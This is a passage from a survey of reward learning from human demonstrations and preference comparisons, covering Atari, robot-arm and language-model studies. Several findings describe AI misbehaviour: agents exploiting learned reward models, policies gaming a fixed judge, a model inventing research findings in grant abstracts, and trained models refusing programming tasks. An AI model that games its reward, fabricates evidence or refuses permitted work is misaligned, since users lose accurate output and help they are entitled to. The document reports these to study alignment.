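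Most of this work also asks people to separate safety from performance, either by supplying the task reward or by answering a separate question about safety. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that ordinary preferences mix several objectives in unknown proportions, and tries to learn from them without that separation. A person who prefers a slower trip may be objecting to a dangerous turn in the faster one or may just enjoy the ride, so preferences have the same ambiguity between constraint and reward as demonstrations.

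## Studies in which people give demonstrations and comparisons

In most of the experiments so far, a program simulated the expert and behaved much as the learning algorithm assumed it would. People fit those assumptions less well because they press the wrong button, judge by criteria the designer didn't have in mind, and sometimes exaggerate to make a point. The studies with real people are small, but they show which of these behaviors matter.

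### Nine Atari games

An early system that used both kinds of data learned to play Atari video games without seeing the score. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, started from recordings by an expert game tester, who had played between three and nine episodes of each game. Training then had four steps:

1. Train a policy to imitate the recordings.
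2. Let it play, cut its play into clips of about 1.7 seconds, and ask a judge which of two clips is better.
3. Fit a reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. Train the policy on the reward model while it continues to imitate the recordings, then collect more comparisons and repeat.

In most runs the judge was a program that consulted the game's score. With this judge, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring. An untrained agent rarely scores in these games, so the judge has almost no basis for preferring one of its clips to another.

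Beating an algorithm that imitates a person is easier than beating the person. These are average scores with 6,800 simulated comparisons, plus some that the system generated by assuming the tester's clips were better than the early policy's:

| Game | Game tester | Agent trained on the learned reward | Agent trained on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
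| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent with the learned reward did worse than the tester in six games. The agent trained on the true score also did worse than the tester in five of those, which suggests that the learned reward was often not the main problem. The tester was mediocre at Enduro, and the demonstrations held the agent back in that game.

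Demonstrations also took little human time. Ibarz and colleagues assume that a person can make 750 comparisons an hour, so the full set of comparisons would take about nine hours, while the recorded demonstrations for a single game lasted between 12 and 84 minutes. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

### How human judges differed from the score

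In other runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning made the comparisons. The results were similar to those from the program's comparisons in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Careless mistakes explain only part of this. The contractors gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, and when Ibarz and colleagues added random errors at that rate to the program's answers, only Montezuma's Revenge suffered much. The reward model already allowed for some carelessness by assuming that one answer in ten was random:

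P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05

Suppose A is so much better that the ordinary formula puts the probability of a wrong answer at 1 in 22,000. A single mistake would then change the fitted rewards a lot. The correction keeps the probability of every answer at 5% or higher.

The judge's consistent habits did more damage. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge marked down clips in which the character died, although dying did not lower the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward sometimes favored missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

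Ibarz and colleagues count all of this as error because they treat the game's score as the true reward. That is debatable for the deaths, since someone who dislikes watching the character die may be expressing a real preference that the score omits. They may instead be trying to coach the agent towards a higher score, and the labels don't distinguish the two. The dropped ball is more clearly an error, because presumably nobody wanted the agent to drop it.

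In a further experiment, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the score collapsed. Exploits hadn't lasted in the original runs because the judge kept seeing fresh clips and could mark new exploits down. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the same remedy, repeated correction, with simulated people. It depends on the judge being able to recognise an exploit from the clip, which is easier in a game like Pong than in a loan portfolio.

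### A rough prior, then precise questions

Robots with many joints are much harder to operate than the tester's game, so people's demonstrations of robot tasks are often poor. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called DemPref that therefore uses demonstrations only to find roughly the right region of possible rewards. It then collects comparisons to narrow that region down.

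If Φ lists the features of the demonstrated trajectory, such as the gripper's distance from a goal, the prior for their weights w is

P(w) ∝ exp(β·w·Φ)

A small β gives the demonstration little weight. In simulation, one demonstration and ten questions gave as accurate a reward as 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration, depending on the task. On the task that was hardest to demonstrate, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, because poor demonstrations concentrated the prior around the wrong reward.

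Fifteen people then trained a physical robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each tried both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, and ordinary IRL, with five demonstrations. They steered the arm with a keyboard, which many found difficult. Participants significantly preferred DemPref, both for the robot's behaviour and as a system to use again (p = 0.02 for each). They didn't find it significantly easier to use, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

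Many of the robots trained by IRL never tried to reach the goal. The method had put too much weight on avoiding the block, which did little harm in the training layout but kept the arm away from the goal when the block stood closer to it. The published formula for the prior suggests a possible cause. It leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann model, which also depends on w. If every available route stayed 30 centimetres from the block, the full model would leave the weight on that distance unchanged, because the person had no alternative, but the shortened formula would raise it. If the IRL condition used the same shortcut, this may have contributed to the excess weight.

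A follow-up paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), proves that to gain the most information, a system should collect demonstrations before asking comparison questions. This is because the system can adapt its questions to what it has already learned, while a demonstration is the same whenever the person gives it.

They also found a flaw in how DemPref chose its questions. It looked for pairs of trajectories where either answer would be expected to rule out a large share of the candidate rewards. Two identical trajectories pass this test perfectly because each answer has a 50% chance under every candidate and so appears to eliminate half of the total probability, though neither provides any information. The improved method looks for questions whose answer is uncertain to the robot but should be clear to the person. In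 studies with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with the physical arm, participants found these questions significantly easier.

Some problems with demonstrations remain even with better controls and better questions. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. An accurate recording of such a person's driving would therefore be misleading evidence about what they want from the car.

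### Ranked and failed demonstrations

DemPref uses demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. LEOPARD, a 2025 method by Brown and colleagues, trains on both throughout. It also accepts demonstrations of what not to do, and rankings among the demonstrations. It treats good demonstrations as better than the agent's own behaviour and failed ones as worse. In four simulated environments, it outperformed an earlier combined method and the usual sequence of demonstrations followed by comparisons.

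None of the study's data came from people. A trained agent supplied the demonstrations, which were ranked using the true reward, and a program generated the comparisons from the Bradley-Terry formula. Even in these ideal conditions, no mixture of data was best in all four environments. Good demonstrations alone worked best in two, good demonstrations with comparisons in the third, and a mixture of all the data types in the fourth. The study assumed that good demonstrations are always better than the agent's own behavior. With a human demonstrator, that would be wrong in a game like Enduro, where the agent outperformed the human tester.

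### Telling people what to look at

A person who demonstrates a task with several requirements may attend to some and neglect others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use comparisons to fill such gaps. In their example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. The system keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the features they covered well, discards what they implied about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, hardly matter. Its questions then focus on the neglected features. It can also give an explanation, for instance that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and ask the person to concentrate on that.

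Twelve participants tried the ordinary prior and the corrected prior, each with and without explanations. They answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The corrected prior and the explanations each brought the learned reward significantly closer to the true one (p < 0.001), and using both helped more. Participants also found questions with explanations easier to answer. But they didn't rank the four versions significantly differently, and some disliked concentrating on a single feature when they wanted to balance several.

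Merker and colleagues' simulations suggest that these participants were at least partly right. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the results got worse. Answers that consider only the laptop show that the mug should stay away from it, but not how much extra distance is worth compared with keeping the mug upright.

The experimenters told participants the four objectives at the start of the study and repeated them before each condition. Participants gave no demonstrations. Instead, a simulated demonstrator produced the initial data, with the same random seed for everyone. The system was also given the feature that the demonstrator had neglected, which it would normally have to infer. The study shows that people can communicate an objective they have just been told, and that explanations help them do so. It provides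 less evidence about objectives people have never put into words, or about how well the method handles other gaps in the initial data.

Comparisons are often recommended as less work than demonstrations. Merker and colleagues checked this by comparing their participants' workload ratings with those of 12 other people, who had physically guided a robot arm in an earlier study:

| Rating from 0 to 100 | Comparisons | Physical demonstrations | Significant difference? |
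|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | No (p = 0.205) |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | No (p = 0.658) |

As expected, clicking a button was less tiring than moving a robot arm. The ratings provide no good evidence that comparing is mentally easier, although with 12 people in each group the study could have missed a moderate difference. The clearest advantage of comparing was therefore that it took less physical effort. That wouldn't carry over to written demonstrations, such as a doctor's model answer, because writing takes little physical effort too.

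### Performing a task and teaching it

IRL normally assumes that the expert is simply doing the task. Someone who knows that a learner is watching may do it differently. In 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a teacher who works out what an observer would infer from each possible trajectory, and favours the ones that point to the true reward:

P(teacher shows trajectory j) ∝ P(observer infers the true reward from j)^α

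The larger α is, the more consistently the teacher picks the most informative trajectory.

Two experiments, each with 60 people, tested the model. In the first, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some, the performers, earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Others, the teachers, earned one if a partner could learn the goal's location from watching them. For two of the goals, the model identified routes that made the destination clearer. Teachers took such a route on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for performers.

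In the second experiment, coloured tiles could be safe or could take away points. Performers went straight to the goal, while teachers took detours across several safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth between them. When Ho and colleagues gave the trajectories to a standard IRL algorithm, it learned more accurate rewards from the teachers than from the performers, even though it assumed that everyone was just performing the task.

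A simplified version shows how assuming the wrong intention can mislead a learner. Suppose two equally short routes lead to a goal. One crosses white tiles, which are always safe, and the other crosses orange tiles, which are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A performer picks either route at random if orange is safe, and always takes the white route if it isn't. After seeing a performer take the white route, an observer should believe that orange is safe with probability 1/3. But a careful teacher who knew that orange was safe would have walked on it to show this, so if the demonstrator is such a teacher, the white route proves that orange is dangerous.

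Mistaking this teacher for a performer leaves the learner with unnecessary doubt, but that is safer here than mistaking a performer for a teacher, which makes the learner certain that orange is dangerous when it sees the white route, and wrong one time in three. Mistaking a teacher for a performer is not always the safer error, though. If someone paces back and forth on orange tiles to prove that the tiles are safe, an algorithm that expects efficient behaviour may infer that the person enjoys being on them.

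Human observers seem to benefit from thinking about a demonstrator's intentions. Ho, Littman and colleagues later showed people recordings of demonstrations that were meant to teach and of others that weren't (*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*). They told observers either that the demonstrator was trying to communicate or that the demonstrator wasn't. People learned better when the demonstrator had meant to teach, and also when they believed that the demonstrator had.

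Developers usually know enough about their data to make a reasonable guess about whether the demonstrations are performances or lessons. The bank decisions that a method like FairIRL could learn from are performances, because the loan officers were only trying to make loans. Examples that an expert prepares for a training set are more likely to be lessons.

### When the model of the person is wrong

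An algorithm can also be wrong about the person's skill. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) simulated demonstrators with different skill levels, which correspond to different values of β in the Boltzmann model. An algorithm that assumed the wrong level had about 100 times as much regret as one that estimated skill and reward together.

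They also applied the joint method to data from six people, who each marked preferred roads and forbidden areas on a warehouse map and then steered a simulated robot across it once. One person's route had two good explanations. The person either drove well and didn't care about the roads or drove badly and didn't care about the forbidden areas. Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so we can't tell from the data which explanation was right, or whether the method was right about the other five.

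A wrong β also distorts what an algorithm infers from comparisons. Suppose the lender's expert from earlier sections has w = 1 and β = 50. She prefers rule Q to P about 95% of the time and Q to R about 62% of the time. An algorithm that sets β to 100 overestimates how careful she is, so it infers differences in value that are half their true size. It then gets w = 0.7 from the first pair and w = 1.1 from the second, and this disagreement reveals the mistake. If the algorithm estimates β and w together from both pairs, it recovers the correct values.

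In a one-step task like this, many repeated demonstrations would provide the same check. But researchers rarely have more than a few demonstrations from each person, and those include errors of execution as well as judgement. Estimating β doesn't correct for a consistent habit. The Atari judge's dislike of deaths would look exactly like a reward for staying alive, however many clips the judge compared.

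Explanations add another assumption that can fail. When Merker and colleagues' system asks people to focus on the laptop, its model treats their answers as if the laptop were all they considered. If someone still picks a trajectory because it keeps the mug upright, the system will wrongly attribute the choice to the laptop. The good results suggest that this didn't happen often enough to cancel the benefit of explanations, at least over ten questions.

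### What the samples allow one to conclude about experts

Twelve or 15 people can be enough to establish a large average effect when each person tries every version of a system, as in the DemPref and coffee-mug studies. Groups this small can't rule out less common problems or show how much experts disagree. About 28% of random groups of 12 would include no one with a difficulty that affects one person in ten. If a fifth of all doctors applied a stricter standard than the rest, a sample of 12 would contain only two or three of them on average.

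Few of the participants were experts. The Atari game tester is the clearest example of one, but was poor at some of the games. The contractors were new to reinforcement learning, and Merker and colleagues' participants had an average age of 24. Their inexperience matters less for judging whether a mug is about to hit a laptop than for judging a diagnosis.

The tasks were also short, with a handful of features that the researchers had usually chosen in advance. In the robot studies, the experimenters told participants what the robot was supposed to do. This lets researchers measure success, but it leaves out the problem of unwritten limits. The metric elicitation study came closer to that problem by letting ten people apply their own view of diagnostic errors. Annotators of language-model answers also have to rely on their own judgement.

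None of these studies gave people the same amount of time for demonstrations alone, comparisons alone and a combination of the two. DemPref's participants compared the combination with demonstrations alone. The Atari contractors' comparisons always supplemented the tester's recordings, and Merker and colleagues' participants corrected a simulated demonstrator. The results support adding comparisons to demonstrations, but they don't show whether people could have taught the same tasks equally well with comparisons alone.

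## Language-model experiments with demonstrations and preference data

Language-model researchers can come closer to that comparison, because they can train copies of one model on different mixtures of data and test every copy in the same way. Here a demonstration is a written answer to a prompt, and a preference comparison is between two such answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a *token*, a word or part of a word. Adding a given token to a given text always has the same result, so the dynamics are known, unlike those of the cars and robots in earlier sections, and only the reward is missing.

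### Copying answers and ranking them

Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrated answers more probable. Its loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

loss = −log π(y | x), averaged over the demonstrations

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with the expert's answer y. It is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer's probability is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. If all three probabilities were 0.9, the loss would be 0.32.

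When the expert's answer becomes more likely, other answers must become less likely, but the loss doesn't depend on which ones, so a harmless rewording counts the same as a dangerous mistake.

Preference methods do distinguish between the alternatives. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model r by lowering

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), averaged over the comparisons

where people preferred y₁ to y₂, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. The developers then train the language model to maximise its average reward minus α times its KL divergence from a *reference model*, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain, the best policy for this objective is

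π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the Boltzmann model again, with 1/α in place of β and a head start for whatever the reference model already tends to write.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses this formula to do without a separate reward model. Solving it for r gives α·log(π*/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels when two answers are compared. Putting this into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

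loss = −log σ(α·log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − α·log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)])

DPO needs less memory and is easier to run than RLHF, but it can go wrong when the comparisons cover few of the possible answers. In an example that Zeng and colleagues repeat from earlier work, a reference model gives answers 1 and 2 half the time each and never gives answer 3. The only comparison prefers 1 to 2. A policy that gives answer 1 a tenth of the time and answer 3 the rest of the time has the lowest possible DPO loss, although the comparison doesn't include answer 3. RLHF can't produce that policy, because its formula multiplies by the reference model's probability of each answer, which is zero for answer 3.

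### Splitting a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

The largest direct test of the two kinds of data comes from Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*. They carried out more than 1,000 training runs on models with up to 8 billion parameters. For budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, they gave all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of the budget to demonstrations and the rest to comparisons. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. The four tasks had different sources of data and different measures of success:

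| Task | Source of the training data | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Reddit users' own summaries, and people's comparisons | How often GPT-4o prefers the result to a reference summary |
| Helpfulness | The public HelpSteer datasets | How often GPT-4o prefers the result to a reference answer |
| Following precise instructions | The public Tülu 3 dataset | Share of instructions followed |
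| School maths | Solutions and judgements by GPT-4o | Share of correct final answers |

With a budget of fewer than about 1,000 examples, the models did best when every example was a demonstration. With larger budgets, they did better as the share of comparisons rose. On every task except instruction following, models trained on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as models trained on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations.

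Training on comparisons alone worked badly, especially in maths. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the maths answers to find out why. Before this training, the model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when instructed to work step by step. After training on 10,000 comparisons, it showed its working more often but still didn't follow the required format and was hardly better at maths. Using less than 10% of the same budget for demonstrations, before training on comparisons, raised maths scores by 15 to 20%.

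This is probably because DPO penalises a model for moving away from the reference model, and the reference model here didn't reason in steps. Weakening the penalty helped slightly. Agents that learned from comparisons alone got stuck in Montezuma's Revenge for a similar reason.

These results assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. In the maths task, a worked solution from GPT-4o cost about $0.0023 and a judgement cost $0.0011. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written answer and $0.67 for a comparison. They also tried price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Under most of them, the best plan was still to collect some demonstrations and then many comparisons. A larger share of demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

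The study is good evidence about how to train small models on familiar tasks, but weaker evidence about learning from experts. In two of the four tasks, GPT-4o judged which results were better, and in maths it also supplied both the demonstrations and the preference data. The study also put demonstrations at a disadvantage, because it only trained the models to imitate them.

### Getting a reward out of demonstrated answers

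Zeng and colleagues describe how to learn a reward from demonstrations by alternating between two steps. The first trains a reward model to score the expert's answer above the language model's latest answer to the same prompt. The second trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores higher, with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. The language model then writes new answers for the next round. The first step can use the same reward-modeling loss as RLHF, with the expert's answer always treated as the preferred one, so people don't have to compare answers.

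A model trained with a learned reward may generalise better than one that copies demonstrations, because it practises on its own text. A copying model trains only on what experts wrote, but in use it must continue its own text. If it has a 1% chance of straying at each token, it will stray at least once in 87% of 200-token answers, and the demonstrations don't show it how to recover. In the worst case, everything after the first mistake is also bad, so the expected error grows with the square of the length. A learned reward also scores flawed text, so the model can learn to recover from its mistakes.

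The theory is inconclusive, though. Zeng and colleagues also cite a recent analysis in which copying gets no worse with length, provided that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Training a large network never quite reaches that minimum, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how much the difference matters.

A more practical reason to expect a difference is that demonstrations often contain only a finished answer. A model that copies them learns to answer immediately, whereas a model rewarded for its finished answer can work through the problem first.

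The reward model, or *critic*, may learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of judging how good it is. If experts write short answers and the language model writes long ones, the critic can separate them by length alone. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, argue that such cues stop working during training. Once the language model has learned to write short answers, the critic can no longer use length to distinguish them from the experts' answers and has to rely on less superficial differences.

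The same process also uses up the deep differences. When an ideal critic sees equal numbers of answers from both sources, the probability it gives to an answer being the expert's is

p / (p + q)

where p is how often the expert gives that answer and q is how often the model does. If the expert gives it 80% of the time and the model 20%, the critic's probability is 0.8. When the model also reaches 80%, it is 0.5, and the critic no longer favours the answer. A critic of this kind records what the model still gets wrong at the moment, so the final critic may be a poor description of what the expert wanted.

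Zeng and colleagues' own test started with a model that had already been trained on the demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning. It scored 5.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a language model grades. Two rounds of training with a learned reward raised the score to 6.60. A related method called SPIN, which trains directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two. The improvement shows that supervised fine-tuning had not extracted everything useful from the demonstrations. Because another language model wrote all of them, the test doesn't show whether the same is true of demonstrations by human experts.

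### Four emails against 500 comparisons

DITTO, introduced by Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, applies the same idea to one person's writing. It starts with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on fewer than ten examples. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts. The algorithm treats the person's text as better than any of these answers, and answers from newer versions of the model as better than those from older versions. Of the training pairs, 70% compare the person's text with the current model's, 20% compare it with an earlier model's, and 10% compare text from two versions of the model. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, writes new answers, and repeats the process.

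As with the lender's choice of rule Q, each demonstration counts as a comparison with every alternative, but here the alternatives are samples from the model. With ten samples for each demonstration, four demonstrations produce 40 pairs per round.

Shaikh and colleagues first trained models on seven emails, blog posts or news articles by each of 20 writers. GPT-4 judged which of two methods' outputs was closer to another text by the same writer. DITTO won 77% of these comparisons on average, and supervised fine-tuning won 65%.

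They then asked 16 people, many of them PhD students who knew how to write prompts, to supply four example emails. The participants could edit a draft by GPT-4, and they typically changed nearly half of it. Later they compared emails for two new tasks without knowing which method had written them:

| Method | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the four emails | 55.5% |
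| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with instructions that the participant wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

In the fourth row, people had every chance to explain what they wanted, but their explanations worked less well than their examples. This isn't a clean test, since DITTO retrained a smaller model and the instructions only steered GPT-4. Participants in the metric elicitation study also had trouble stating their preferences directly.

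The comparison with preference data was much smaller. One author supplied four demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of outputs. Training on all 500 pairs brought no improvement over DITTO when the pairs came from the original model, and it still fell short of DITTO when they came from a model already given supervised fine-tuning on the four demonstrations.

The advantage of four examples over 500 judgements depends on where the pairs came from. The original model wrote nothing like the author's emails, so the author was choosing between two texts that were both far from the intended style. As with Larian and colleagues' random comparisons, more informative pairs might have done much better. The experiment also covered only one person's taste in emails, and Shaikh and colleagues call it a preliminary approximation.

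### Critics in place of answer checkers

Three later methods use critics to teach models to reason. Developers usually teach reasoning through reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that rewards correct final answers. Nobody has a checker that can tell whether a poem is good or a grant proposal is convincing, but there are plenty of examples of both.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one language model as both writer and critic. The writer reasons and then answers a question. The critic receives that answer and an expert's, in an order that may or may not be random, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded for picking correctly, and the writer is rewarded when the critic picks the writer's answer instead. Ties earn smaller rewards. Old answers stay in the critic's training data so that it can still detect tricks the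 writer used earlier.

Bou and colleagues' method, reinforced adversarial learning, uses a separate judge model, which can be much larger than the writer model. The judge is given one final answer at a time, without the reasoning. The writer's only reward is the probability the judge assigns to that answer being a reference answer.

Both teams tested their methods on problems that have a checker but kept the checker out of the training. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the largest model or judge that each team reported for the task:

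| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned critic | Training with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers (Cai and colleagues) | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| General maths problems (Cai and colleagues) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers (Bou and colleagues) | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Reaching a target number in code (Bou and colleagues) | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Molecular formulas from chemical notation (Bou and colleagues) | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

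Much of the advantage comes from being allowed to reason before answering. Copying scored only 0.5% on multiplication because the references contain only the product, so the model has to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Copying won easily on molecular formulas, where Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less. The table therefore doesn't separate the benefit of inferring an objective from the benefit of reasoning. Cai and colleagues tried to separate the two by having the original model write reasoning for each expert answer and then copying both. That scored 12.5% on the first task and 48.6% on general maths, still well below the critic.

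A judge with no answer key could beat the checker partly because it gives different scores to different wrong answers, and those scores tended to be higher when the error was smaller. The checker's reward is all or nothing, so if every attempt at a problem is wrong, the reward doesn't show which was closest. Bou and colleagues also trained for longer with the judge than with the checker, and they needed a large judge for the harder tasks. With a small judge, accuracy on the coding task was only 71.8%.

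Neither team could check correctness on the tasks they cared about most. GPT-5 preferred poems by Cai and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model to the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Bou and colleagues had a model write abstracts for grant proposals from their titles alone, then asked people with or working towards biomedical PhDs to pick out the fake from a pair. They wrongly picked the real abstract 55% of the time, no better than chance. This error rate was 21% to 37% for abstracts by the best commercial models and 44% for those by Bou and colleagues' model before training. The 55% figure has a margin of error of 9 points, so it is uncertain whether training made the abstracts more convincing to human readers. The gain was much clearer with a panel of five language models, which the trained model fooled 35% of the time and the untrained one at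 most 4%.

### Rewarding the reasoning itself

The third method needs demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to stop the critic from merely recognising the expert's style. Their critic's good examples include the model's own reasoning whenever it reaches the same answer as the expert, and its bad examples include the expert's reasoning with errors inserted. Because the good and bad examples each contain writing from both the expert and the model, style does little to help the critic tell good from bad.

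The critic can score the reasoning once at the end, every 15 tokens, or at every token. Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks and report that the best version beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases. The version that scores only at the end also won in seven, so the count doesn't depend on picking the best of the three versions.

The gains were less even than that count suggests. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with human-written solutions, the end-scoring version gained about 14 to 16 percentage points. On the medical and general science questions, it ranged from 3.9 points worse to 1.7 points better, and each score had a margin of error of about two points. Scoring every token was unstable. One model reached only 38.4% on GSM8K that way, compared with 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising but accuracy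 did not.

A reward learned from demonstrations has uses that a policy trained to imitate them doesn't. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, which beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. They also inserted single errors into correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best token-level critic, the drop came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% expected by chance.

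Fanconi and colleagues say their method needs no external verifier, but it does check whether the model's answer matches the expert's, which is what an answer key does for a maths problem. The method would be harder to apply to a medical consultation, where two good answers can have almost no sentences in common.

### Why demonstrations won on small budgets

The budget study's results resemble Larian and colleagues' pattern, in which demonstrations work better with small budgets and comparisons work better with unlimited ones. DITTO's result with four emails fits the small-budget part of this pattern.

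The causes are probably different. The theory concerns which rewards remain possible and assumes that the system can then find the best behaviour. In the budget study, the first few hundred demonstrations seem to have mattered because they showed the model a way of answering that it rarely used. That has more to do with exploration than with how many objectives the data rule out. It would also explain why 10,000 comparisons without demonstrations improved maths performance so little, a result the theorem gives no reason to expect.

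The pattern at large budgets also lacks a fair test. Raghavendra and colleagues' models only copied their demonstrations, whereas training with the critics gave considerably better results from the same kind of data. Cai and colleagues compared their critic with DPO, which scored 40.4% on making 24 and 36.9% on general maths, but that baseline always paired an expert's answer with one of the model's own, so it used no human comparisons. A fair test would require collecting several thousand demonstrations and several thousand comparisons from the same experts, learning a reward from each set, and checking which reward was closer to the experts' judgement on new answers.

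The closest test is by Zeng and colleagues, who evaluated reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. A reward model trained only on comparisons was right 71.2% of the time, and one also trained on demonstrations was right 72.6%. The gain is small, and the second model had more data in total as well as a second kind of data. GPT-4 made the comparisons.

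### Task performance and recovered intent

Most of these experiments measure whether a model does a task well. A correct product or molecular formula is an objective that anyone can write down, and the researchers had a program that checked it. Hiding that program during training is a good test of whether a critic can find a known objective, but it doesn't test whether the critic can find unwritten limits, because the task has none.

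In Bou and colleagues' experiment with research abstracts, all the reference abstracts were biomedical, but the prompt asked only for a credible abstract and didn't mention the field. The trained model moved almost entirely to biomedical topics while keeping roughly its original variety. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy against a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they told that the reference abstracts were biomedical. By the end, 125 of that copy's 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. Although the fixed judge was told the intended field, it was easier to exploit than the first model's judge, which had to infer the field and kept learning during training.

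So a critic can recover an unstated requirement. This one was about as easy to recover as any, since every reference displayed it. A limit that experts rarely have to apply would appear in far fewer references.

The grant abstracts show what can go wrong when a quality can't be seen in the text. The later abstracts contained hypotheses that rested on preliminary findings, as real proposals do, but the model had only a title to work from, so it must have invented the findings. A judge that sees only a title and an abstract can learn that good proposals report results, but not that the results have to be true. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both models real results in future.

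Of these experiments, only DITTO's user study had people judge the results against what they themselves wanted. Some of the trained models began to refuse programming tasks, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." The people who wrote those emails and blog posts had presumably never meant to teach this. Shaikh and colleagues avoided the problem by switching the personal training off for unrelated requests. This works if someone knows in advance which requests are unrelated.

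Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learn a reward that depends on only a small set of features of each answer, so a developer can inspect what the critic has learned. They report improvements with and without prior supervised fine-tuning, and one of their models adapts its answers to different audiences. As with the clustering algorithm's list of constraints, the reward can't express a concern that none of the features captures.

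The most informative test of intent would, like the move from California to Texas, put a language model in a new setting where objectives that agreed in training require different answers. Suppose a doctor writes example answers only to questions about serious symptoms, and each answer tells the patient to see someone in person. She may want every patient to get that advice, or only those who need it. Her demonstrations fit both objectives, and so would comparisons on the same questions. Researchers could train a model on those questions, ask it about a paper cut, and see whether the doctor agrees with the reply. Fanconi and colleagues moved their critics between subjects, and a critic trained on medical questions helped to pick better maths answers. But a correct answer was the goal in both subjects, so the experiment did not distinguish between objectives that had agreed in training.

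## Where preference-trained language models depart from what experts intend

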